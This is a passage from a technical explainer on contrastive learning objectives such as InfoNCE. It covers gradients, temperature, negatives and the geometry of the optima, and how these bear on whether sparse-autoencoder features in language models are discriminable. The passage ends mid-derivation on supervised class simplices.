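# Contrastive training, the geometry it produces, and whether that geometry makes features discriminable

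## What is a contrastive objective, and what would it mean for a feature to be discriminable?

Contrastive learning is a family of methods that train neural networks by comparing examples in pairs. A contrastive objective is a loss that is low when the network places matching examples close together in its internal space and non-matching ones far apart. Engineers have trained image, speech and text models this way, often without human labels. More recently, researchers who study the internals of language models have adopted the idea, hoping that a loss that spreads examples apart will also make a model's individual features easier to distinguish. Whether it does depends on which of several meanings of "distinguish" they have in mind.

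### Vectors and pairs

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one list per layer. Such a list is a representation (or an activation, when a researcher reads it out of a working model), and it defines a vector: an arrow from the origin to a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. To compare two vectors $u$ and $v$, contrastive methods mostly use cosine similarity,

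$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out. Most implementations therefore divide every vector by its length at the start, which puts all the points on the unit sphere and makes cosine similarity a plain dot product. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, give two reasons for doing this. Without a fixed length, a network could lower its loss just by scaling its vectors up. And on a sphere a tight cluster forms a cap, which one flat cut can slice off from everything else. In ordinary space a cluster can sit in the middle of the others, where no flat cut isolates it.

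Contrastive training compares an example, called the anchor, with positives, which are treated as similar to it, and negatives, which are treated as dissimilar. Almost any rule can supply the pairs. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, a positive pair is two versions of one photograph, each randomly cropped, colour-distorted and blurred, and the rest of the batch provides the negatives. For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used 400 million pairs of images and captions, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, used neighbouring words as positives. Labels can also define the pairs, so that two photographs labelled "dog" are positives. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and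 Aïvodji (2026) use contrastive training inside a language model and treat two tokens (words or pieces of words) as positives if they come from texts about the same author.

The pairing rule matters because a network can match the pairs without learning what its designers intended. When Chen and colleagues used only one kind of alteration, the network identified the positives almost perfectly but still learned poor representations. They suspect that a network trained only with cropping matches the crops by colour, because two crops of one photograph share a colour distribution and a colour histogram is enough to tell most photographs apart.

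### The loss

The standard contrastive objective is InfoNCE. It works like a multiple-choice question in which the network has to pick the anchor's true positive out of a line-up. For an anchor $i$ with positive $p$,

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_p/\tau)}{\exp(u_i\cdot u_p/\tau)+\sum_{n\in N(i)}\exp(u_i\cdot u_n/\tau)}.$$

Here $u_i$, $u_p$ and $u_n$ are the unit-length representations of the anchor, the positive and a negative, $N(i)$ is the set of negatives, and $\tau > 0$ is the temperature. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the similarities into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the positive, and training minimises its average over anchors.

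A small case shows what the temperature does. Let the positive have similarity 0.9 and two negatives have similarities 0.1 and 0. At $\tau=0.5$ the right answer gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. At $\tau=0.1$ the same three points give a probability above 0.999 and a loss of about 0.0005. Real line-ups are much longer: SimCLR's largest batch, 8,192 images, gives each positive pair 16,382 negatives. (How the loss moves each point is the subject of the next section.)

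van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), who named InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, offered an appealing account of why it should work. Minimising it raises a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one half of a pair reveals about the other. As an explanation of good representations, this has not held up well. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They then built a corrected version that estimates it far better, and the correction did not improve performance on downstream tasks. So the usefulness of contrastive representations must come from somewhere else, and the geometry of the points is the obvious place to look.

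With labels, one anchor has many positives, and there are two natural ways to extend the formula. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared them. Write $P(i)$ for the set of positives, $|P(i)|$ for their number, and $A(i)$ for everything in the batch except the anchor. The sum over positives can go outside the logarithm,

$$\ell_i^{\text{out}}=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(u_i\cdot u_a/\tau)},$$

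or inside it, which up to an additive constant gives

$$\ell_i^{\text{in}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P(i)}\exp(u_i\cdot u_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(u_i\cdot u_a/\tau)}.$$

The two forms behave differently. The inside form gives a low loss once the positives together outweigh the negatives, even if one very close positive makes up most of the sum. The outside form adds a separate penalty for every positive that lies far away. On ImageNet, the standard image-classification benchmark, Khosla and colleagues measured 78.7% accuracy with the outside form and 67.4% with the inside form, so they dropped the inside form. Zehavi and colleagues nevertheless use the inside form on their language-model codes, so findings about one form may not hold for the other.

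*Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping* (Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun, 2006) used an early contrastive loss on pairs of examples. For a pair at distance $D$, the loss was $\tfrac12 D^2$ if the examples were similar and $\tfrac12\max(0,m-D)^2$ if they were dissimilar, so dissimilar pairs further apart than the margin $m$ added nothing to the loss. *FaceNet* (2015) used triplets: an anchor face, another picture of the same person, and a picture of somebody else that had to be further from the anchor than the matching picture by a margin. Radford and colleagues trace the version with many negatives to Sohn's N-pair loss of 2016, which contrastive predictive coding popularised in 2018 as InfoNCE. In early 2020, SimCLR reached 76.5% on ImageNet with a linear classifier on representations learned without labels, matching a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained with labels.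 Supervised contrastive learning followed within months and reached 81.4% with a larger network. In 2021, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. Those accuracies are now dated, but researchers still judge a representation by how well a simple classifier performs on top of it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers start with a trained network and want to read its activations. Reading them one neuron at a time works poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on seemingly unrelated inputs (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that are not quite at right angles. This causes little interference as long as few features are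 present at once. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses superposition mathematically.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a few active entries out of a very long list and then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z_q(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_q\cdot h+b_q),\qquad \hat h=b_D+\sum_{q=1}^{Q}z_q(h)\,d_q.$$

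The first equation is the encoder. Each $z_q$ is a latent, with its own weights $e_q$ and offset $b_q$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector of all $Q$ latents is the code. In the decoder, each latent multiplies a fixed vector $d_q$, and the sum plus an offset $b_D$ gives the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_q z_q(h)\,\|d_q\|,$$

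where the squared term measures reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. This is the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The length $\|d_q\|$ is there to close a loophole, since otherwise training could shrink the latents, lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate, and escape the penalty. Other designs do without the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

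Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are attractive because a person can inspect their latents one by one. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and one latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. However, the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), also points out that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether an SAE recovers some specified structure must be tested separately.

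### What "discriminable" can mean

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen activations from labelled examples. It computes $w\cdot h+b$ for an activation $h$ and predicts that the property is present when the result is positive. A feature direction is a vector in representation space whose dot product with an activation tracks some property of the input. One candidate is the probe's $w$, and another is the mean activation on inputs with the property minus the mean on inputs without it. Templeton and colleagues use the term for an SAE's decoder vectors, scaled to unit length. These methods may give different vectors for the same concept.

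With that in place, a claim that a concept is discriminable could mean any of the following:

- Class separability: some classifier, usually a linear one, can tell the classes apart from the whole representation.
- Latent selectivity: one latent is active on the concept and inactive elsewhere.
- Causal specificity: changing a direction changes the behaviour tied to the concept and little else.

Rectangular photographs show how a representation can have class separability without latent selectivity. If each print is represented by its width and height, the linear rule "width minus height is above zero" perfectly separates landscape prints from portrait ones. But neither width nor height alone is enough to tell them apart, since a print 20 centimetres wide may be either. A coordinate equal to width minus height, with negative values set to zero, would be a selective latent for "landscape",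 and an SAE encoder could compute it. Causal specificity is a separate property. Widening a portrait print until it becomes landscape also increases its area, so the edit works but is not specific.

Class separability is the easiest of the three to measure and to achieve. van den Oord and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to their speech representations and recognised 64.6% of speech sounds, out of 41 possible. A classifier with one hidden layer got 72.5%, so some of the information was there but not linearly accessible. Overstating separability is a more common error than missing information in this way, because in high-dimensional spaces with few examples, a hyperplane can separate the examples under nearly any labelling. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports a perfect linear split of the training data in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. A test of separability should therefore at least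 use held-out accuracy. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) adds a useful control by subtracting the accuracy that the same probe gets when fitted to randomly assigned labels.

To measure latent selectivity, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits a one-variable classifier to every latent and keeps the best latent for each class. This test is strict, but anyone browsing latents for discoveries needs each one to make sense on its own. A concept can fail the test if it is split across several latents, or if a more specialised latent absorbs part of it. For example, an "animal" latent may not activate on dogs because a "dog" latent activates instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an inactive latent does not show that the information is missing. Using latents can also reduce accuracy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues,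 2025) compared probes on small sets of SAE latents (16 or 128) with ordinary methods on the full activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, over 113 classification tasks. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on only 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance.

Testing for causal specificity requires an intervention, and even a successful one needs careful interpretation because it may work through a pathway the model wasn't using. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway.

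Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured all three on the same material. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Simple probes recovered every concept almost perfectly from the SAE codes. Most latents were sensitive to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to approach its best performance. They then steered the models by setting the latent most correlated with a concept to five times its maximum value. This changed the target concept as intended, but it also changed others. Averaged over concepts, the effect on the target was between 0.25 and 0.84 times the summed effect on unrelated concepts, depending on the SAE and model. This is a harsh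 test, because the ratio adds up many small side effects and five times the maximum is a large intervention. The sentences also came from an artificial grammar with four concepts. Even so, good separability scores did not predict clean steering in a setting that should have favoured it.

The contrastive loss InfoNCE depends on the representations only through their dot products. Rotating all the representations together changes their coordinates but leaves the dot products, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A low loss therefore cannot identify one coordinate as the one for dogs or for past tense. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) prove that under idealised sampling contrastive training recovers the underlying factors of the data, but only up to a rotation or reflection, and they describe the general conditions for recovery as incompletely understood.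 The loss rewards telling pairs apart, which does not imply that any one direction or latent stands for a concept. If one does, something besides the contrastive loss must have determined it.

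## How do the pull and the push act on each example?

Networks learn by gradient descent. After each batch, every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With InfoNCE, these updates turn the anchor's representation toward its positive and away from its negatives, and the softmax probabilities determine how strongly each one pulls or pushes.

### The gradient, step by step

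Let $h$ be the anchor's raw representation and $r$ its length, so that $u=h/r$ is its point on the unit sphere. Write $s_j=u\cdot u_j$ for the cosine similarity between the anchor and candidate $j$, where the candidates are the positive $p$ and the negatives $n$. The softmax probability of a candidate is

$$\pi_j=\frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s_k/\tau)},$$

and the loss is $-\log\pi_p=-s_p/\tau+\log\sum_k\exp(s_k/\tau)$. The derivative of the long logarithm with respect to any $s_j$ is $\pi_j/\tau$. The positive also appears in the term $-s_p/\tau$, so

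$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_p}=-\frac{1-\pi_p}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_n}=\frac{\pi_n}{\tau}.$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $1-\pi_p=\sum_n\pi_n$. The weight on the pull therefore always equals the total weight on the pushes, as Wang and Liu (2020) pointed out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. Both are close to zero when the positive has almost all the probability.

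Since $s_j=u\cdot u_j$, the chain rule turns these numbers into vectors:

$$-\nabla_u\ell=\frac1\tau\Big[(1-\pi_p)\,u_p-\sum_n\pi_n u_n\Big].$$

The last step accounts for the division by length. Lengthening $h$ does not change $u$, so only the part of the gradient at right angles to $u$ survives, and it shrinks by a factor of $r$ (*PACE* (2026) gives the derivation). Removing from $u_j$ its component along $u$ leaves $u_j-s_ju$, an arrow along the sphere's tangent. The direction of descent for the raw vector is

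$$-\nabla_h\ell=\frac{1}{r\tau}\Big[(1-\pi_p)(u_p-s_pu)-\sum_n\pi_n(u_n-s_nu)\Big].$$

Suppose the positive has cosine 0.8 with the anchor and two negatives have cosines 0.6 and 0.0.

| Candidate | Cosine | Probability at τ=0.1 | Share of push at τ=0.1 | Probability at τ=1 | Share of push at τ=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 0.88 | – | 0.44 | – |
| Nearer negative | 0.6 | 0.12 | 99.8% | 0.36 | 65% |
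| Farther negative | 0.0 | 0.0003 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 35% |

At τ=0.1 the farther negative might as well be absent. At τ=1 it supplies about a third of the push.

Examples with equal weights can still move the anchor by different amounts, because the movement also depends on the length of the tangent arrow $u_j-s_ju$. This length is $\sqrt{1-s_j^2}$, which is 0.6 for the positive and 0.8 for the nearer negative. At τ=0.1 and $r=1$, the pull on the anchor has size 0.72 and the push from the nearer negative has size 0.95. The arrow shrinks as a positive approaches the anchor, so a positive that is already close exerts little pull.

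The candidates move too. In most set-ups, the same example serves as a positive for one anchor and a negative for another. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026), which concerns choosing skills for language-model agents, works out how these roles move a single stored item. A query for which the item is wrong pushes it away with weight $\pi/\tau$, a query for which it is right pulls it in with weight $(1-\pi)/\tau$, and the item settles where the pushes and pulls balance.

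### Temperature

The ratio of two candidates' probabilities is $\exp(\Delta s/\tau)$, where $\Delta s$ is the difference between their similarities. Cosine similarities range from −1 to 1, so at τ=1 the positive can have at most $e^2\approx 7.4$ times the probability of a negative. At τ=0.1, a difference of 0.2 produces the same ratio.

Wang and Liu analyzed the loss at extreme temperatures (τ). As τ approaches zero, only the most similar negative matters, and only if it is closer than the positive. As τ grows, all negatives push equally. They also trained image networks at temperatures in between, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and other datasets, and fitted a linear classifier to the networks' features. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.8% at τ=0.07, 56.4% at 0.3 and 48.3% at 1.0. It was 39.3% with equal pushes, and the network learned nothing useful with the zero-temperature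 loss.

They explain this as a trade-off between uniformity (how evenly the representations spread over the sphere) and tolerance (the mean similarity between images of the same class). At low temperatures, the loss pushes hardest on an anchor's nearest neighbours, which often belong to the same class. Raising the temperature τ from 0.07 to 1.0 on CIFAR-100 increased tolerance from 0.10 to 0.34 and reduced uniformity.

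One of their results does not fit this explanation well. They also tried equal pushes from only the 4,095 nearest negatives. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for InfoNCE at τ=0.3. But the mean similarity within a class was only 0.03, so the features of two images from the same class were almost at right angles on average. Features from different classes had also moved apart, and a linear classifier could still separate them. Classes can evidently be separable without high similarity within each class. The result also suggests that concentrating the push on near negatives is what helps, and that the exponential is only one way to do so.

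No single temperature suits every task. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 1 and reports that CLIP, which learns its temperature, starts at 0.07 and ends at 0.01. *Turning Generators into Retrievers* (2026) studies how to find places from written descriptions, and there a fixed temperature of 0.03 worked better than 0.02, 0.1 or a learned value.

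Part of the reason is the number of negatives. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) considers a positive at similarity $C$ and $N-1$ negatives at $-C$, for which the gradient has size

$$\left|\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial C}\right|=\frac{(N-1)\,2/\tau}{(N-1)+\exp(2C/\tau)}.$$

At τ=0.25 and $C=1$, the best possible arrangement, this is 0.003 with one negative and 0.04 with fifteen. With the 16,382 negatives in SimCLR's largest batch, it would be 6.8 out of a maximum of 8. A temperature that lets training settle with few negatives can therefore still produce a strong push when there are many.

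*Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) argues that temperature does not change what training converges to. This is consistent with Wang and Liu, because the target in that theory is a set of probabilities, and the similarities needed to produce them do depend on τ. In the paper's experiments, examples of different classes ended up more similar at higher temperatures. *TeMo* (2026) gives each pair its own temperature, low for dissimilar pairs and high for similar ones. Training starts with a fixed low temperature, because varying it before the points had spread out made the results worse.

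### How many negatives, and which ones

The negatives in a batch are a sample of all the negatives an anchor could have. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of independently drawn negatives grows, the gradient of InfoNCE converges to that of a fixed function of the whole distribution of representations. Small batches give a noisier version of this gradient and can also distort the geometry. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows this distortion with four examples on an ordinary sphere. If all four share a batch, they spread out evenly, with every pair at cosine −1/3. If training always uses the same two batches of two, the examples in each batch move to opposite points on the sphere, but nothing controls the angle between one pair and the other.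 The average similarity is still −1/3, but examples from different batches can nearly coincide. Real training reshuffles its batches, which weakens the effect, but an extra loss term that reduced the variance of the similarities between negatives still improved results, especially with small batches.

Larger batches contain more false negatives, which are negatives that share the anchor's concept. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so among 16,382 random negatives about 16 will show the same kind of object as the anchor. Those 16 are likely to be among the negatives most similar to the anchor. If the negative at 0.6 in the worked example were another photograph of the same breed of dog, then at τ=0.1 nearly all of the push would separate two pictures that belong together. The problem is much worse in narrow datasets. *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes training on a set of memes with two categories,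 where about half of a random batch shares the anchor's category. It addresses this by merging several datasets before drawing batches. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a review, also warns about false negatives in narrow domains and large batches.

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared ordinary contrastive training with a version that uses labels to leave out false negatives, which are negatives from the same class as the example. Both runs had the same starting weights, batches and image alterations. With $C$ balanced classes, the two losses differ by an amount of order $1/C$. On five image datasets, the two runs produced more similar representations when there were more classes and when the temperature $\tau$ was higher, as the gradient would suggest. The bound in the accompanying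 theorem contains a factor of $e^{2/\tau}$, which is about 55 at $\tau=0.5$ but 485 million at $\tau=0.1$, so it guarantees nothing useful at low temperatures.

Without labels, a method can guess which negatives are false, meaning that they actually match the anchor. *RzenEmbed* (2025) drops a negative from the denominator if its similarity to the positive exceeds a threshold. Because similarity alone cannot distinguish false negatives from hard ones, the filter may also remove hard negatives, which are close to the anchor but really are different, and from which the network has the most to learn.

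*What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight training strategies by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that takes images and text, under the same settings. The score is the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked answer was the labelled one, averaged over 36 datasets. Plain InfoNCE scored 65.1. Two methods that give extra weight to high-similarity negatives scored 63.9 and 64.8, and two that only reduce the effect of false negatives scored 64.3 and 65.0. A method called B3, which mines hard negatives, filters out false ones and fills batches with related examples, scored 69.0. Giving similar negatives extra weight in B3 lowered its score to 68.6.

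Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise, but the 3.9-point gain from B3 is harder to dismiss. Combining techniques doesn't always help, since another combined method only matched the baseline. The authors' explanation is that giving similar negatives extra weight also strengthens the push from false negatives. They also found that a wider gap between the average similarity of positives and that of negatives did not reliably mean better retrieval. The average can improve while some queries still have a wrong answer ranked above the right one.

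Mined negatives can also cause a problem if they never serve as positives. *BindCLIP* (2026) matches candidate drug molecules to pockets on proteins, and adds molecules that closely resemble the right one as negatives for every pocket. Nothing pulls these molecules closer to the pockets, so they can all end up in a distant region of the space, where the network rejects them without learning the fine differences between them and the right molecule. *BindCLIP* counters this with a term that keeps each mined molecule fairly close to the one it resembles.

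### What the softmax gets wrong about the hardest negatives

The softmax can be read as a model of a contest in which each candidate's score is its similarity plus an independent random amount, and the highest score wins. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, candidate $j$ wins with probability exactly $\pi_j$. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) asked whether this model is reasonable for cosine similarities, which cannot exceed 1.

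They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random draws. A Gumbel model suits values whose upper tail thins out exponentially. Values that run up against a ceiling usually need a Weibull model, which describes their remaining distance to the ceiling. The shape parameter is zero for a Gumbel model and negative for a Weibull model. It was −0.39 when they fitted it to the highest negative similarities from a trained image encoder.

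The two models differ most when similarity is close to 1. Under softmax, a rise in similarity from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies a negative's weight by the same factor as a rise from 0.89 to 0.99. Under the Weibull model, the score is a constant times $-\log(1-s)$, so it depends on how much $1-s$ shrinks. The rise from 0.5 to 0.6 shrinks $1-s$ by a factor of 1.25, while the rise from 0.89 to 0.99 shrinks it by a factor of 11. Changing the temperature cannot turn one model into the other.

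To see which fits better, Erol and colleagues blended the two scores,

$$T_\lambda(s)=(1-\lambda)s-\lambda\log(1-s),$$

and fitted $\lambda$ and the temperature on half of their batches. They then checked how much probability the blend gave to the true positives in the other half. Over three image datasets and two sizes of network, the best $\lambda$ lay between about 0.33 and 0.50. The blend improved the average log-probability by 0.22 to 0.36 nats per anchor, which means that a typical positive got 1.25 to 1.43 times as much probability as under softmax. So softmax is a poor fit for some anchors, but a pure Weibull model would not be right either.

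They also compared the negatives that get pushed away with the negatives that cause mistakes. For each anchor, they drew random sets of negatives and recorded the similarity of any negative that was closer to the anchor than the positive was. Almost all of these had very high similarity. However, much of InfoNCE's total push acts on negatives of low and medium similarity, which almost never cause mistakes. The push on each one is very small, but there are hundreds of them.

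The corrected loss, WEINCE, sets the blend separately for each anchor, based on how close that anchor's hardest negatives come to the ceiling. On CIFAR-100, it raised linear-classifier accuracy from 50.0% to 53.3% with a smaller network and from 51.2% to 56.0% with a larger one. Elsewhere, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.4 points, except with the smaller network on Tiny-ImageNet, where it fell from 30.8% to 30.7%.

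A stronger focus on the hardest negatives helped here but hurt in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where the settings were quite different. Erol and colleagues trained small vision networks at τ=0.5, where InfoNCE spreads its push widely, so there was probably more to gain from concentrating it. Their measure of mistakes also ignores labels, so it counts a failure whenever another picture of a dog is more similar to the anchor dog than the anchor's altered copy is. The analysis identifies these negatives but doesn't show which of them should be pushed away.

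### A pull with no push

Without negatives, all that remains of the loss is $-s_p/\tau$. A network can minimise this by giving every input the same output. Every positive pair then has similarity 1, the pull $u_p-s_pu$ is zero, and training stops with a representation that contains no information. This is complete collapse. In a milder form, dimensional collapse, the representations vary but occupy only a few of the available dimensions. With negatives, a constant output also has zero gradient, but its loss is high, and once the points differ slightly the push can spread them further. (An SAE has its reconstruction error to work against collapse, a case for a later section.)

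Several methods nevertheless do without negatives. One of them, VICReg (2021), adds penalties on the statistics of a batch. A variance penalty applies whenever the standard deviation of a coordinate across the batch falls below a set value, which rules out a constant output. The network could still satisfy this penalty by copying one varying quantity into every coordinate, so a second penalty discourages covariance between coordinates. In a sense these penalties also push, but they act on coordinates rather than on pairs of examples.

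Another way to avoid collapse is to change how the model is trained. BYOL and SimSiam, two image methods from 2020, pass the two versions of a photograph through two branches. A stop-gradient treats one branch's output as a fixed target, so that only the other branch moves toward it. The moving branch also has a predictor, a small extra network that predicts the target's output. A constant output would still give a perfect score, but in practice training tends not to reach it.

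Is avoiding collapse enough? Pokle, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning*, studied the question on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They generated each input by sparse coding,

$$x=Mz+\epsilon,$$

where $z$ is a list of hidden factors, most of them zero, the columns of $M$ are perpendicular directions (one per factor), and $\epsilon$ is noise. Two random maskings of $x$ formed a positive pair. The encoder was a single layer with weights $W$ followed by a ReLU, and it succeeded if its outputs matched the factors in some order.

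Their theorem covers the simplest case, with no noise, one active factor at a time, and $M$ equal to the identity matrix. If the columns of $W$ have unit length, every $W$ with all entries positive minimises the loss without negatives. For example, the encoder could map two factors to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The outputs haven't collapsed, since each factor has its own consistent output, but they have cosine 0.96 and both factors activate both coordinates. The contrastive loss rules this out because it also pushes the outputs apart. Non-negative outputs at right angles cannot share an active coordinate, so the only minimisers give each factor its own coordinate.

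Experiments with ten factors and some noise mostly agreed. For each true direction, Pokle and colleagues took the cosine with the best-matching neuron, and they reported the lowest of the ten. When each factor was active with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, a simplified SimCLR scored 0.83, 0.90 and 0.57 respectively, and a simplified SimSiam scored 0.47, 0.45 and 0.37. So the contrastive method also did poorly when the factors were less sparse. Without negatives, a predictor helped only if the weights started close to the right answer, and then the lowest cosine rose from about 0.7 to 0.87.

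Pokle and colleagues trained a one-layer encoder on masked synthetic data, a much simpler setup than those used in practice, and BYOL outperformed the leading contrastive methods on real photographs when it appeared. But BYOL's advantage was in benchmark accuracy, which measures class separability. Pokle and colleagues measured whether each factor had its own neuron, which is much closer to latent selectivity.

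## What arrangement of points minimises the loss?

If a network could place every example anywhere on the sphere, it would minimise InfoNCE without labels by putting the two members of each positive pair together and spreading the pairs evenly over the sphere. With labels, it would minimise the loss by putting each class on a single point and setting those points as far apart as possible. Real networks cannot place examples freely, so training may not produce these arrangements.

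### Alignment and uniformity

InfoNCE grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of negatives $M$, because every negative adds a term to the denominator. Wang and Isola subtracted that growth and worked out what remains as $M$ goes to infinity:

$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\big(\mathcal L_M-\log M\big)=-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[u\cdot u^{+}\big]+\mathbb E_{u}\Big[\log \mathbb E_{u^-}\,e^{u\cdot u^-/\tau}\Big].$$

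Here $u^+$ is the positive of $u$, and $u^-$ is a random example from the data. The alignment term, on the left, is lowest when the two members of every positive pair map to the same point. The uniformity term, on the right, is lowest when the points are uniformly distributed on the sphere. With $M$ negatives, the loss differs from this limit by order $1/\sqrt M$.

Why does an even spread win? The exponential matters here. The average of the plain dot product $u\cdot u^-$ is the squared length of the mean vector, which is zero for any arrangement centred on the origin, including one with half the points at each pole. The exponential penalises close pairs much more than it rewards distant ones. For points on a circle at τ=0.5, the uniformity term has these values:

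| Arrangement | Uniformity term |
|---|---|
| Everything on one point | 2.000 |
| Two opposite points | 1.325 |
| Four corners of a square | 0.868 |
| Eight equally spaced points | 0.824 |
| Uniform | 0.824 |

More generally, an uneven density on the circle is an even one plus some waves. When we average the exponentiated similarity over all pairs, each wave adds its squared amplitude times a positive number, so any unevenness raises the average. These positive numbers shrink quickly for finer waves, so eight clumps score within about 0.00002 of a perfectly even spread. On higher-dimensional spheres, spherical harmonics replace the waves. Strictly, this argument covers a version of the term with the logarithm outside both averages, but Wang and Isola show that the two versions have the same minimiser.

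Wang and Isola trained a small network to place CIFAR-10 images on a circle, which is easy to plot. Contrastive training spread the images more evenly than random weights or ordinary classification training did, and positive pairs lay close together. They also trained networks directly on measures of alignment and uniformity, with no contrastive loss, and got comparable or better results on downstream tasks.

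Perfect alignment and perfect uniformity cannot both hold on a finite dataset. If all versions of a photograph share one point, then 50,000 photographs occupy at most 50,000 points, and that is not a uniform distribution.

### When some examples align better than others

Positives rarely coincide exactly in practice. Two crops of a plain blue sky are easy to match, while a crop of a dog's ear and a crop of its tail are not. Cai and colleagues describe this with a potential $U(z)$, which is minus the average similarity between an example at position $z$ and its positive. Low values of $U$ mark the regions where alignment is good. They then hold $U$ fixed and ask which density of points $\rho$ minimises

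$$F(\rho)=\frac1\tau\int U(z)\,\rho(z)\,dz-H(\rho),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the density is. The answer is the Gibbs distribution, which physicists use for particles that settle into low-energy places while heat scatters them:

$$\rho^*(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-U(z)/\tau}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to 1. This equilibrium is unique because $F(\rho)$ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\rho$ to $\rho^*$, minus $\log Z$, and that divergence is zero only when $\rho = \rho^*$.

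If positives have average similarity 0.9 in one region and 0.7 in another, the density in the first region is about 1.5 times as high at τ=0.5, 7.4 times as high at τ=0.1, and 55 times as high at τ=0.05. So at low temperature nearly all the points lie where alignment is close to its best, and entropy spreads them out within that region. Cai and colleagues therefore call uniformity a tie-breaker and reject the view that it is a global force opposing alignment. Their result agrees with Wang and Isola's in the ideal case where every positive pair coincides, because $U$ is then −1 everywhere and the Gibbs distribution is uniform.

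The assumptions are fairly strong. During real training $U$ is not fixed, because moving the points also moves their positives, and the loss as a function of the network's weights is generally not convex. The link to InfoNCE needs infinitely many independent negatives. It also needs a sharp kernel, meaning that similarity peaks when two points coincide and τ is small enough that the push depends only on the nearby density. The encoder (the network that maps inputs to points) must also be flexible enough to produce the equilibrium.

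Cai and colleagues tested the equilibrium on an ordinary sphere with a hand-made potential that had two wells. They moved a cloud of particles downhill on the energy, and at each temperature the cloud closely followed the Gibbs distribution. This confirms the mathematics for a fixed potential, but there was no encoder in the test. (The result covers one kind of input. Images and captions together behave differently, as a later section explains.)

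### With labels, the classes form a simplex

Labels change the optimum, because different images of the same class now attract each other. Suppose each of $K$ classes already sits on one point, with unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

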